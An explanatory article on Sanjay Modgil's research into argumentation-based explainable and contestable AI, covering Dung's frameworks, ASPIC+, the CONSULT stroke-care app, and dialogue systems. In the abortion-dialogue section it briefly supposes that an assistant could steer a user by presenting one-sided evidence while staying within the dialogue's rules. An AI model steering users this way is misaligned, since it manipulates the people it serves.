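# Sanjay Modgil on argumentation as a basis for explainable and contestable AI

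## Modgil's claim and the model of reasoning behind it

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program builds arguments for and against a conclusion and works out which ones hold up against the others. Some of its researchers see it as a way to make automated decisions easier to understand and dispute. They reason that if a system decides by weighing arguments, the record of that weighing can serve as the explanation, and a person can object to any part of it (a premise, an inference, or the ranking of one reason above another). Sanjay Modgil has developed this case in several papers, most of them co-authored.

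King's College London lists Modgil as Reader in Artificial Intelligence. He and Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in AI and law, developed ASPIC+, a framework for building arguments from premises and rules, with preferences among them. Modgil describes his recent work on his web page as an attempt to join human and machine reasoning through dialogue, so that future AI systems make decisions in line with human values.

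### Reasoning that takes conclusions back

In classical logic, new premises can add conclusions but never remove one, a property that logicians call monotonicity. Everyday reasoning is non-monotonic. A loan officer sees a healthy income and concludes that the applicant can repay, then learns that the figure is two years old and withdraws the conclusion, although the first step contained no error of logic. Researchers in the 1980s and early 1990s built many logics to capture this kind of reasoning. In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* (2017), Modgil described their common problem as one of arbitration. When new information conflicts with an old conclusion, or with an assumption behind it, the reasoner must decide which to give up. People weigh conflicting claims in much the same way when they argue.

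Phan Minh Dung turned that likeness into a theory in 1995. He starts with an argumentation framework, a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are attacks. The theory considers only which arguments attack which, not their content. The task is to find extensions, which are sets of arguments that a reasoner can accept together. No member of an extension may attack another member, and the extension must defend all its members. A set *E* defends an argument *X* if, for every *Y* that attacks *X*, some *Z* in *E* attacks *Y*.

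A set that meets both conditions is admissible, and an admissible set that also contains every argument it defends is a complete extension. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, and each graph has exactly one. A preferred extension is a complete extension that is not contained in a larger one, and a graph may have several. A cautious, or sceptical, reasoner considers an argument justified only if it belongs to every extension of the chosen kind, while a credulous reasoner requires it to belong to at least one.

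An invented example shows the calculation. A bank's system holds three arguments about a loan application:

- A: grant the loan, since the applicant's income covers the repayments.
- B: the income figure is out of date.
- C: last month's payslip confirms the figure.

B attacks A, which relies on the figure, and C attacks B. Without C, nothing attacks B, so B is in, and A is out because nothing defends it against B. The grounded extension is {B}, which is also the only preferred extension, so the bank has no accepted argument for lending. When C is added, nothing attacks it, so C is in. C attacks B, so B is out, and A is back in because C defends it. The grounded extension is now {A, C}, which is again the only preferred extension. (The set {C} is admissible but not complete, because it omits A, which it defends.) The bank had a reason to lend, lost it when B was added and regained it when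 C was added, although nobody edited A.

The argument games that Modgil describes present the same result as an exchange. A proponent puts forward an argument and must answer every attack that an opponent makes on it. Here the proponent plays A, the opponent replies with B, the proponent answers with C, and the opponent has no move left. These three moves are most of an answer for someone who wants to know why the loan was approved, and they are easier to follow than a pair of sets.

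Dung and later researchers also proved that for several established non-monotonic logics, including logic programming and Reiter's default logic, the conclusions of the justified arguments are exactly those the logic licenses. This extends the idea to systems that engineers did not design around arguments. However, the proofs establish only that the conclusions match, so a program using one of these logics may have reached them by different steps from those in the arguments.

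### ASPIC+ and the role of preferences

Dung's theory takes the attacks between arguments as given. This helps the mathematics but weakens explanation, since a person who learns only that B attacks A cannot judge whether the objection is any good. *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) lists what the abstraction omits: the internal structure of arguments, their conclusions, and the way preferences determine defeats. ASPIC+ puts these back. In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018, first published in a journal in 2013), Modgil and Prakken developed a general version that accommodates a broad range of underlying logics.

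An ASPIC+ argument starts from premises and applies rules to them. Strict rules admit no exceptions, whereas defeasible rules support a conclusion that further evidence can overturn. Suppose that A rests on the premise that the income figure is current, and on a defeasible rule that an applicant whose income covers the repayments should get the loan. The framework then allows three kinds of attack:

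- Undermining attacks a fallible premise. B does this to A.
- Rebutting attacks the conclusion of a defeasible rule: "the applicant defaulted on two earlier loans, so refuse".
- Undercutting attacks the use of a defeasible rule: "the bank wrote that rule for salaried staff, and this applicant works on commission". This gives no reason to refuse the loan, only a reason not to rely on the rule.

Structured arguments in an extension can have conclusions that are inconsistent when taken together, even though the arguments do not attack one another, and a bare graph does not show this. ASPIC+ therefore specifies conditions on the arguments, attacks and preferences that guarantee mutually consistent conclusions in any extension. Without such a guarantee, the bank could give an applicant a record that supported both lending and refusing.

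An attack can fail if its target is the preferred argument. Modgil names several grounds for preferring one argument to another: the reliability of its source, the certainty of its premises, a legal principle that gives newer legislation priority, or a ranking of the values that different options serve. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, count an attack by *X* on *Y* as a defeat only if *X* ⊀ *Y*, meaning that *Y* is not strictly preferred to *X*. Extensions are then computed from defeats alone. Undercutting attacks are an exception in ASPIC+ because they succeed regardless of preferences.

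The loan example treated C's attack on B as one-way. Suppose instead that B and C each come from a defeasible rule. B's rule is that figures more than a year old are usually out of date, and C's is that a recent payslip showing the same amount usually confirms a figure. Their conclusions contradict each other, so each argument rebuts the other, and the outcome depends on the preference between them. B's attack on A succeeds whatever that preference is.

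| Preference | Defeats | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B and C defeat each other; B defeats A | empty | {A, C} and {B} |
| C over B | C defeats B; B defeats A | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| B over C | B defeats C; B defeats A | {B} | {B} |

Without a preference between the conflicting arguments, a system that follows the grounded extension accepts none of them, while the preferred extensions give a loan officer two coherent positions to choose between. A preference is enough to decide the case, so a refused applicant may well want to dispute it more than any premise.

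Standard ASPIC+ cannot represent that dispute, because it takes preferences as fixed and supplied from outside. Modgil considers this unrealistic, since people often argue about preferences and values. In work partly with Trevor Bench-Capon, he extended Dung's theory so that preferences must be justified by arguments. An argument for preferring A to B attacks B's attack on A, and other arguments can attack that argument in turn. In 2017 he still called the matching extension of ASPIC+ preliminary. That extension is important to the claim about objecting, because without it the bank could record its most consequential choice without giving a reason.

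### Explaining a decision and contesting it

A decision is explainable if someone can give a person the reasons for it in a form they understand. It is contestable if the person can challenge it with reasons and the decision changes when the challenge succeeds. A decision can easily have one property without the other. Suppose the bank refuses the loan on the graph without C and tells the applicant that the income figure is out of date. The explanation is accurate and clear, but if the bank gives the applicant no way to add the payslip to the graph, the applicant cannot challenge the refusal. If an appeals desk takes objections but gives no reasons, applicants can object but have to guess what to object to.

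Argumentation looks well suited to closing this gap because an objection has the same form as everything else in the record. The payslip becomes another node, and the system repeats the calculation. The formalism cannot settle the institutional questions of who may add an argument, who checks it, and whether the bank acts on the new result.

Other researchers have made contestability an explicit goal. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) criticize most current AI research for neglecting it, even though guidelines such as the OECD's and regulation of automated decisions call for it. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) still described it as a "mandatory, yet ill-defined, safeguard" that lacked a formal definition.

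European law also covers contesting and explaining decisions in different provisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If an organisation makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's explicit consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August 2026 that they were still a draft before the European Parliament.

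Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets a person ask the deployer (the organisation that used the AI system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must draw on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike GDPR Article 22, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision. It does not oblige the deployer to change anything. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that the explanations must still be good enough for consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

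As of December 2026, the right in Article 86 applies, but the rules that define its scope do not. The AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and the exceptions listed in Holistic AI's *Article 113* do not include the chapter that contains Article 86. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It is unclear how much an applicant can get from the right before then. In *Beyond Silos*, a 2023 essay on regulation, Modgil calls for an interdisciplinary body to advise regulators but does not base the proposal on argumentation.

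### Where Modgil and his co-authors make the claim

Kökciyan, Parsons and colleagues (2021) make the part of the claim about explanation most directly in *An argumentation-based approach to generate domain-specific explanations*, a 2020 conference paper with Modgil as the last of five authors. They begin by objecting that many AI systems make decisions for people, often without giving reasons. They note that users find it helpful to examine the arguments behind a recommendation, and they see this as a strong case for building decision-support systems around argumentation. They add that the GDPR strengthens the case because it requires transparency, but they don't discuss the right to contest.

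Kökciyan and colleagues also qualify their own claim, saying that simply presenting an extension "falls short of constituting an explanation", since a reader who sees a set of accepted arguments learns neither why they were acceptable nor much about the arguments that lost. They therefore keep the successful attacks alongside the accepted arguments and give each type of argument and attack a sentence template in plain English, an approach they call "explainability by design". On this view, an explanation is built from the record of how the arguments were weighed, but someone still has to write the sentences that make that record readable.

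The opening of the 2024 paper comes closest to stating the part of the claim about objecting. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues ask for explainability and for AI decisions that "accommodate inputs from human users", especially where a decision has ethical weight. Accommodating input is a weaker requirement than allowing contestation, because a system could collect a user's preferences in advance and never reverse a decision. The dialogues they go on to propose are stronger, because a user can question a premise or bring a counter-argument that changes which claim stands.

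The word "contestable" does not appear in either paper or in Modgil's 2017 paper, which argues for dialogue as a way to align AI with human values rather than as a means of explanation. The term comes from Leofante, Moreira and others. It fits Modgil's work to the extent that a user's argument can enter the framework and change the result.

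## A stroke-care system that explains its advice

CONSULT (Collaborative Mobile Decision Support for Managing Multiple Morbidities) is a research system that applies this approach to people recovering from a stroke. King's College London led the project, and Modgil was one of the researchers. The university announced a £1.6 million research-council grant for it in *KCL Researchers get £1.6 million grant to make healthcare mobile* (2016). CONSULT is an Android tablet app that helps patients follow the treatment plan agreed with their doctors. Most published examples concern blood pressure, because controlling it helps prevent a second stroke.

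### From data to arguments

Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues, in *Applying Metalevel Argumentation Frameworks to Support Medical Decision Making* (2021), a paper that Modgil co-wrote, drew the system's requirements from focus groups with patients and health professionals. It should combine information from different sources, take preferences into account and explain its decisions. CONSULT has four kinds of input:

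- Sensors: a blood-pressure cuff, a smartwatch that records heart rate, and a chest patch that records the heart's electrical activity (ECG).
- Health records, which supply facts such as the patient's age, ethnic origin and past trouble with particular drugs.
- Clinical guidelines, mainly the hypertension guideline from NICE, the body that issues treatment guidance to doctors in England, and advice from the NHS website.
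- Preferences, such as which of two painkillers the patient would rather take.

The developers express all of this as logical facts and rules. One rule makes a calcium-channel blocker (a common blood-pressure drug) an option for patients over 55 unless they cannot tolerate it. A reasoning engine builds arguments from the rules and determines which are justified. Another component writes explanations. Patients see the results on a dashboard or through a chatbot, whose original version offered a fixed menu of replies.

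Some of these explanations are very simple. Jane, a 60-year-old stroke survivor in the 2021 paper, has an average blood pressure of 142/86. The app displays an amber alert with the explanation that 142 lies between the limits of 134 and 150. No argument opposes the alert, so a threshold rule would have explained it just as well. Argumentation is more useful when reasons conflict, as they often do when choosing a drug.

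For these choices, CONSULT relies on argument schemes, which are fill-in-the-blank templates for common forms of argument. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued many of them, along with critical questions, the standard ways to challenge each form. CONSULT's main scheme recommends considering a treatment because it promotes the patient's goal. *Argumentation Schemes for Clinical Decision Support* (Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2021) gives four critical questions for this scheme. Has the treatment failed for this patient before? Has it caused side effects? Do the patient's circumstances rule it out? Are there alternatives? An unfavourable answer becomes a counter-argument, which may have critical questions of its own.

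Sassoon and colleagues, again including Modgil, developed the schemes with one general practitioner (GP), who also checked the results on the test cases. They say this gives them confidence that the schemes capture that doctor's approach. In 2021 they did not yet know whether other doctors reason the same way, and they were preparing a comparison with a panel of GPs.

### Baula's treatment

In their 2020 paper, Kökciyan and colleagues work through the case of Baula, a 32-year-old of African origin who has had a stroke and has high blood pressure. Her GP has put her on drug c, a calcium-channel blocker. At a follow-up visit her blood pressure is 130/90, which they take as a sign that c is working, but her ankles are swollen. Drug d, a thiazide-like diuretic, is an alternative.

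An algorithm called EvalAF builds the argumentation framework. It fills in the treatment scheme in every way that the stored facts and rules allow, which produces one argument for c and one for d. It then goes through the critical questions for each argument, adds any counter-arguments that the facts support, and does the same for those. Baula's case yields four arguments:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
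|---|---|---|
| arg1 | The goal is to reduce blood pressure, and c promotes it | Offer c |
| arg2 | The goal is to reduce blood pressure, and d promotes it | Offer d |
| arg1.1 | Baula has taken c, and it caused swollen ankles | Do not offer c |
| arg1.1.1 | c was effective when Baula took it | Offer c |

EvalAF finds the attacks with attack schemes, which the paper introduces. An attack scheme is a template that specifies when one argument attacks another, so each attack has its own premises and the system can explain it. One scheme covers every attack that comes from a critical question. Another, called ALT, is specific to medicine. It makes arguments for two treatments attack each other if the treatments are alternatives for the same goal.

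| Attack | From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| att1 | arg2 | arg1 | d is an alternative to c |
| att2 | arg1 | arg2 | c is an alternative to d |
| att3 | arg1.1 | arg1 | c caused a side effect |
| att4 | arg1.1.1 | arg1.1 | c was effective despite the side effect |

The paper's formula for att4 misprints the target, arg1.1, as arg1. The diagram and the premises of att4 both have arg1.1, and the published result depends on it. If arg1.1.1 attacked arg1 instead, nothing would counter the side-effect argument, and d would be the only option.

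With the correct target, nothing attacks arg1.1.1, so it is accepted. It defeats arg1.1, so the swollen ankles no longer count against c. That leaves arg1 and arg2, which attack each other. Each defends itself, but they cannot both be accepted together, so there are two preferred extensions: {arg1, arg1.1.1} and {arg2, arg1.1.1}. Baula can stay on c or switch to d. The paper leaves the decision to her GP, who should also consider what she prefers.

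A further algorithm, ExpAF, turns each extension into sentences. It takes every accepted argument, and every attack that an accepted argument makes, and fills in the template for the relevant scheme. For the extension that recommends d, the output is roughly as follows, with the last sentence verbatim:

- arg2: consider d at step 1, because it promotes the goal of reducing blood pressure.
- att1: d and c promote the same goal, so they are alternatives and should not be offered together.
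- arg1.1.1: c can be considered, because it was effective at time t1.
- att4: "The scheme sef is a critical question of the scheme se".

### Problems with the explanation

Baula would learn nothing from the sentence for att4, which only names two schemes, yet it is the only sentence with any connection to her swollen ankles. ExpAF describes accepted arguments and the attacks they make. The side-effect argument is not accepted in either extension, so neither explanation mentions the symptom she reported. In this case, adding attacks to the output does not help explain why an argument was not accepted.

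A template that used the drug's name and the side effect, both of which the system has, would fix the sentence. It could produce "Swollen ankles do not rule out c, because c lowered your blood pressure". But the paper gives each scheme only one template, and this attack scheme covers every critical question. To get sentences this specific, developers would have to write a separate template for each pairing of a question with the argument it challenges.

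The sentence for arg1.1.1 points to a problem in the reasoning itself. The paper's table of arguments lists "offer c" as the conclusion of arg1.1.1, yet this argument belongs to the extension that recommends d. The accepted conclusions therefore include both "offer c" and "offer d", although the explanation of att1 rules out offering both. The framework allows this because ALT applies only to arguments built from the treatment scheme, and arg1.1.1 is built from a different scheme. ASPIC+ has conditions that guarantee consistent conclusions. Kökciyan and colleagues sketch how to translate ASPIC+ arguments and attacks into their model, but do not show that this guarantee carries over.

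The paper does not discuss the clash, but the developers could repair it in at least two ways. They could weaken the conclusion of arg1.1.1 to "the side effect does not rule out c", which would remove the contradiction and leave both extensions as they are. Or they could extend ALT to every argument for offering a treatment. Then arg2 and arg1.1.1 would attack each other, and the preferred extensions would become {arg1, arg1.1.1} and {arg2, arg1.1}. Baula would choose between staying on c because it works and switching to d because c made her ankles swell, which is probably how she and her GP would describe the choice.

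### Contesting the advice

The paper does not show what happens when a patient objects, but its definitions are enough to work out an example, which is not in the paper. Suppose Baula disputes the premise that c was effective. She would have some grounds, since CONSULT's 2021 rules raise an amber alert when average diastolic pressure (the lower figure) is between 84 and 95. Hers was 90, although on a single visit.

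If her GP agrees and removes the premise, EvalAF can no longer build arg1.1.1, and att4 disappears with it. Nothing now attacks arg1.1, so it is in, and arg1 is out. Arg2 is also in, because arg1 was its only attacker. The one preferred extension is {arg2, arg1.1}, so only d remains. Baula's objection has changed the advice through steps that anyone can trace.

However, the change came from editing the stored facts, not from adding an argument. Kökciyan and colleagues suggest that facts about a patient may count as axioms, premises that allow no exceptions. If the effectiveness of c is an axiom, no argument can attack it, and Baula needs someone with access to the database to change it. If it is a fallible premise, she could undermine it with her own argument.

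Rules are harder for a patient to contest than facts. An earlier paper by Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues, *Towards an Argumentation System for Supporting Patients in Self-Managing their Chronic Conditions* (2018), encodes NHS advice as a rule that swollen ankles rule out calcium-channel blockers, even when the drug works. That rule would have taken Baula off c. In the 2020 version, the drug's effectiveness can outweigh the side effect. Doctors may have good reasons to favour one version, but the choice decides her case, and the explanations she would receive don't mention it.

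### Arguing about preferences and attacks

Baula might also accept every fact and rule and still want to switch because she dislikes having swollen ankles. Such preferences are outside the framework in the 2020 paper, but the 2021 paper includes them by using metalevel argumentation, which Modgil and Bench-Capon had introduced ten years earlier. Claims about arguments (that one is justified, defeats another, or is preferable to it) become arguments themselves, which people can challenge.

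The paper's example is again Jane, who now has back pain and could take ibuprofen or naproxen. Assume that the arguments for the two drugs attack each other because the drugs are alternatives. The metalevel framework then follows four rules, where X and Y stand for the two arguments:

- "X defeats Y" attacks "Y is justified".
- "X is justified" attacks "X is rejected".
- "X is rejected" attacks "X defeats Y".
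- "X is preferable to Y" attacks "Y defeats X".

If Jane has no preference, every claim in this framework has an attacker. The grounded extension, which CONSULT uses here, is therefore empty, and neither drug is justified. If she says she prefers ibuprofen, nothing attacks that claim, so it is accepted. It rules out "naproxen defeats ibuprofen", which leaves "ibuprofen is justified" without a surviving attacker. The argument for ibuprofen is then justified, the argument for naproxen is rejected, and the record shows that her preference decided the outcome.

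Her GP could now object by entering the opposite preference. The two preferences would attack each other, and the grounded extension would be empty again until someone gave a reason for ranking one above the other. The GP could also question why the arguments attack each other at all. Kökciyan and colleagues point out that people may disagree about whether two options exclude each other, and a metalevel framework lets them challenge the reason for an attack. Modgil's earlier extension of Dung's theory needed special algorithms, but existing software can solve the metalevel version because it is an ordinary graph of arguments and attacks.

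None of this determines whose preference should prevail. The 2018 paper describes Eric, a stroke patient who prefers lifestyle changes while his GP prefers to prescribe a drug. In an illustrative dialogue, Eric also denies having had an earlier mini-stroke that his test results indicate. The paper resolves this disagreement by assuming that the GP's argument is stronger and adding an argument that says so. That is reasonable for a test result, but much less so for a choice about how Eric wants to live. The 2021 paper does not work through a conflict over that kind of choice. It mentions Jane's possible preference for ibuprofen only briefly, and the example it calculates in full is her blood-pressure alert, where there is nothing to dispute.

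### Trials with users

*In the wild pilot usability assessment of a connected health system* (2020), by Balatsoukas, Kokciyan and colleagues including Modgil, reports the only completed user trial described in these papers. Six healthy volunteers, all staff or students at King's, used CONSULT for seven days. After a day of training and practice, they used two versions of the app for three days each, one with only the dashboard and one that also had the chatbot. The researchers logged what the volunteers did and interviewed them after each version.

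The volunteers liked having all their readings in one place, and they liked that the chatbot started a conversation when their blood pressure was high. But they struggled to interpret the data, especially the ECG readings, and found the conversation unnatural compared with talking to a GP. The logs showed no difference in use between the two versions. The study had only six people and three days per version, so it provides little evidence about whether the chatbot is useful.

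The pilot tested usability, not whether anyone understood the explanations or could successfully challenge a recommendation. Balatsoukas and colleagues acknowledge that it was small and short and included no stroke survivors. The 2021 paper concludes from it that real users could use the system "over an extended period", but the pilot lasted only one week.

The Health Research Authority's *CONSULT User study version 1.0* describes a plan for a larger follow-up study, in which about 40 stroke survivors and carers would use both versions over 17 days, and dates the ethics committee's opinion to August 2019. Nearly four years later, CONSULT's *Participant Information sheet* (2023) was still inviting stroke survivors to take part. As of December 2026, the team does not appear to have published any results from this study.

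Even a completed study might not show whether the explanations work. Its listed measures include usability, engagement and perceived usefulness, but not whether patients understand the reasons for a recommendation or can get a wrong one changed. According to the information sheet, the app would also display synthetic blood-pressure, heart-rate and ECG data instead of participants' own readings, so they may examine its explanations less closely.

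### A chatbot that takes questions

In *EQRbot* (2023), Castagna, Garton and colleagues designed a new chatbot for CONSULT, partly in response to complaints raised in the pilot about conversation. Modgil is not an author, though three other CONSULT researchers are. EQR stands for explanation, question and response. The chatbot opens with one detailed explanation, then answers questions about it.

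The opening explanation comes from a new argument scheme that combines practical reasoning with an appeal to expert opinion. It states the patient's current condition, the expert source and its field, the recommended action, the expected result, and the goal and value it serves. In the paper's example, Frida is pregnant and has a fever and headache from COVID-19. The chatbot recommends paracetamol, citing NICE as its expert source. Frida asks why it relies on NICE, why it chose that field of expertise and whether there are alternatives. Each answer comes from an argument that the reasoning engine has already accepted.

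Frida can type her questions in the messaging app Telegram instead of choosing from a menu. The chatbot prompts her for a question and brief context, removes common words, reduces the rest to their dictionary forms and returns the stored explanation that matches best. Her wording can therefore affect which answer she gets, but not the medical reasoning behind it.

Castagna and colleagues compare the two chatbots on five features and judge theirs better on four, including free text and a more familiar messaging app. They report no findings from users and were still planning a two-week user study, so they had not yet shown that patients find the new conversations more natural or the explanations more satisfying.

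The design also limits what a patient can contest. If several explanations are acceptable, the chatbot starts with one chosen at random. Someone in Baula's position could hear the case for c or for d without learning that there was a choice. The chatbot cannot change its stored answers during a conversation. If Frida objected that paracetamol had made her ill before, the chatbot would look for the closest matching explanation and would not reconsider the recommendation. The advice could change only if the new information were added to her health record or preferences and she started the conversation again.

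## Challenging a decision through dialogue

CONSULT's chatbot can answer a patient's questions, but nothing the patient types changes its advice during the conversation. In his 2017 paper on dialogue, Modgil describes exchanges in which an objection changes the outcome. He starts from the argument games of Dung's theory, where the proponent and opponent can use only the arguments and attacks in a graph that exists before play begins. In a dialogue, the parties create the graph as they talk. Each builds arguments from its own beliefs and from anything the other has said, and their statements go into a shared record.

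The parties can also do more than exchange arguments. They may:

- claim something without giving a reason
- ask why a claim or premise is true
- attack an argument with a counter-argument
- concede a point
- retract an earlier statement

Every move after the first replies to one earlier move, so the moves form a tree. Asking why counts as an attack, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever made the statement. Answering with an argument counts as an attack on the question. Conceding or retracting does not affect the status of the move it replies to. A move wins if every attacking reply to it loses, so a move with no attacking replies wins. To check whether the opening claim wins, a program starts at the ends of the tree and works back.

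Suppose that the loan applicant opens by claiming that the bank should lend, and the bank's system disputes this:

| What has just happened | Effect | Opening claim |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant has made the claim | Nothing opposes it | Wins |
| The system has asked why | The claim lacks support | Loses |
| The applicant has argued that her income covers the repayments | This answers the question | Wins |
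| The system has argued that the income figure is out of date | This attacks her argument | Loses |
| The applicant has cited a payslip that confirms the figure | This attacks the system's argument | Wins |
| The system has asked why it should trust the payslip | Her latest argument lacks support | Loses |

The last row shows how much depends on the burden of proof. The system has offered no evidence against the payslip, yet the applicant is losing until she answers. Answering a question may take much more work than asking it. Modgil's *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences*, a second paper from 2017, prevents one kind of stalling by barring a party from questioning the same premise of an argument twice. The system could still question each new premise.

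The correspondence result connects winning such an exchange to Dung's theory. If the parties make every relevant argument that the record allows, a claim wins exactly when it is the conclusion of a justified argument in the framework built from that record, so winning does not depend only on skill in debate. Logicians call such a dialogue system sound, because no unjustified claim wins, and complete, because every justified claim does.

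The result concerns what the parties have said, not what they know or what is true. A refusal can be correct by this standard even if the applicant has a payslip at home that she never mentions. She can also win by citing a forged payslip that nobody questions.

### A holiday and a debate about abortion

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues illustrate the approach with two invented dialogues. In one, a personal assistant knows a user's budget and preferred weather and landscape, and offers a week at a beach resort in either Dubai or Miami. The user prefers Miami. When the assistant asks why, the user says that Amnesty International has reported unethical labour practices in Dubai. The assistant then plans the Miami trip.

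Let A be the argument for Dubai, B the argument for Miami and C the argument about labour practices. (The paper swaps the labels A and B partway through its analysis.) A and B attack each other because the user will take only one of the holidays. Without C, the preferred extensions are {A} and {B}, and the grounded extension is empty, so the choice remains undecided. C attacks A, and this attack succeeds unless the user ranks A above C. If it succeeds, A is rejected and B is accepted, and {B, C} is both the grounded extension and the only preferred extension.

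The assistant had offered a choice, so the user could have had Miami just by stating a preference. The reason would matter more if the assistant had already settled on Dubai, because C would overturn that decision by the same steps. The reason also gives the assistant something to apply to later trips, which is a large part of what Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want from such dialogues.

C answers a critical question about A, which is whether the action works against some other value. C is also an appeal to expert opinion, which has critical questions of its own. If the user had mentioned the labour practices without citing Amnesty, C would have been an enthymeme, an argument with a part left unstated. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues would not count it as defeating A until someone supplied the missing support. The assistant could ask for a source, or the user could invite the assistant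 to find one. Users therefore share the burden of proof, and they will need more help from the system if they know little about the subject.

The other dialogue is about whether to make abortion illegal. Its authors admit that this is not a typical decision for an AI system, but use it to show what ethical reasoning requires. The user proposes a ban to SocrAPP, an imagined language-model assistant. SocrAPP asks why, and the user says that abortion ends a life early. SocrAPP then asks what follows from that, and the user completes the argument by adding that all humans have a right to life.

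SocrAPP then mentions a woman's right to choose, which raises the critical question of whether the action would violate some other right. This remark is also an enthymeme, so the user asks what it means, and SocrAPP explains that a ban would violate that right. The two arguments now attack each other. The user replies that the right to life takes precedence, which cancels the attack on the user's argument and puts the proposal ahead. But preferences are also open to challenge, so SocrAPP asks why the right to life takes precedence, and the proposal loses again until the user justifies the ranking with a metalevel argument.

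When neither side can settle which right comes first, the dialogue turns to consequences. SocrAPP cites studies that found giving women the right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries. This sample reply contains evidence for only one side, although Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say that SocrAPP is responding to a request for evidence of both good and bad consequences, and that its role is to explore ethical positions, not to persuade. A real assistant could steer a user in the same way without breaking any rule about legal moves, especially if the user stopped reading after that reply.

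The critical question about rights is new, because Walton's general schemes do not cover this kind of reasoning closely enough. Modgil reports that the developers of a dialogue system that helps clinicians decide who should receive transplant organs also had to write specialised schemes, because the general ones gave people too little guidance in writing arguments. A bank or benefits office would probably have to do the same, and an objection that its schemes did not cover might be hard to enter.

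### Inquiry and persuasion

Most formal work on argument dialogues, including Modgil's on preferences, concerns persuasion, where one party's win is the other's loss. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want to replace persuasion with inquiry, in which the parties reason together towards an answer. They can build one argument between them, for instance when one knows a rule and the other knows the fact that triggers it. Each may also attack its own arguments. If the bank's system held a lending rule that favoured the applicant, it should disclose the rule in an inquiry, even if the rule defeated its own case for refusing, whereas in a persuasion dialogue it would not need to.

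To obtain the correspondence result for inquiry, they assume that the parties are honest and make every move the rules allow. They consider this reasonable because the parties share a goal. The assumption is plausible for someone planning a holiday with an assistant, but much less so for someone contesting a bank's refusal, who may have only a few minutes and little idea which facts matter. The bank also has money at stake and may not want to reveal its rules.

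The assumption's demands depend on what the outcome has to match. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues allow it to match either the arguments that the parties' statements support or those that their combined beliefs support. If the benchmark is the parties' statements, someone only has to draw out the consequences, and software could do that for both sides. Modgil proposes something similar for students, a program that shows who is winning, which moves need an answer and which arguments are available, and this could also help an applicant.

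But this benchmark lets the bank withhold a rule that would help the applicant. Using the parties' combined beliefs would remove that loophole, but only if the bank disclosed everything relevant, and an applicant in a dispute cannot count on that. The model describes how a fair review should go, but a regulator or court would still have to make the bank take part in one.

### What researchers have proved

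Modgil credits Prakken with proving in 2005 that, in dialogues with fixed preferences, a claim wins under perfect play exactly when the grounded extension contains an argument for it. The proof assumes that adding support for one of an argument's premises never weakens the argument. That rules out judging arguments by their weakest link, since the added support may be weak.

Modgil avoids this assumption by letting the parties argue about preferences. In his example, one person says London will be dry because CNN forecasts sunshine, and another says it will be wet because the BBC forecasts rain. The first adds that CNN is statistically more accurate, and the second says the BBC is more trustworthy. The first then argues that statistics are a sounder basis for comparison than instincts about trust. CNN is therefore preferred, and its forecast is accepted.

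Modgil only conjectured a correspondence result for these dialogues, and in 2024 Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues still listed it as something to prove. As of December 2026, no proof appears to have been published, and Modgil's list of papers, *Recent Publications*, has no later title that suggests one. The missing result would cover disputes like the central one in the abortion dialogue, as well as the case of an applicant who accepts every fact in her file but disputes how the bank ranked its reasons.

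There has been more progress on enthymemes. *Towards a sound and complete dialogue system for handling enthymemes*, by Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, summarises a result that they and Modgil proved in 2021. In their example, one speaker argues that the press should not publish information about Bob's affair, partly because he is no longer a public figure. The other replies, "But Bob is the UN envoy for the Middle East." Anyone listening would take this as an objection, but formally it attacks nothing because it does not contradict any part of the first argument. The speaker who is winning in the conversation is therefore not the one winning in the graph until the first speaker asks "So what?" and the second adds that an envoy is a public figure.

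The 2021 proof requires exhaustive dialogues between participants who are honest and who correctly guess what the other has left unsaid. People often guess wrongly, so *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings* (Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, 2022) adds moves for checking and correcting such guesses. For example, Alice says she can eat at a restaurant because she has found a job, and Bob objects that she owes money. Thinking he means her bills, she answers that she has made a deal with her creditors. But he means a debt to Kate that is due that day, so her answer doesn't address his objection. Once they clear this up, his objection stands and her claim loses.

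This removes the need for correct guesses but not for honesty. The system permits dishonest moves, such as an objection the speaker knows is irrelevant, but the guarantee does not cover dialogues that contain them. Andreas Xydis, in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022), reports that his doctoral work produced a system that handles both enthymemes and misunderstandings, and that it is sound and complete provided that participants are "sensible" and honest and the dialogue is exhaustive. In related work elsewhere, *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) gives conditions under which dialogues that explain why a formula is accepted are sound and complete.

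Machines, like people with little time, have trouble considering every argument. Standard accounts based on classical logic assume that a reasoner can build every argument its premises support and check each argument's premises for consistency. But even in propositional logic, deciding whether a conclusion follows from given premises is in general intractable. Marcello D'Agostino and Modgil developed an alternative for reasoners with limited resources, which they explain and extend with van Berkel in *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds*.

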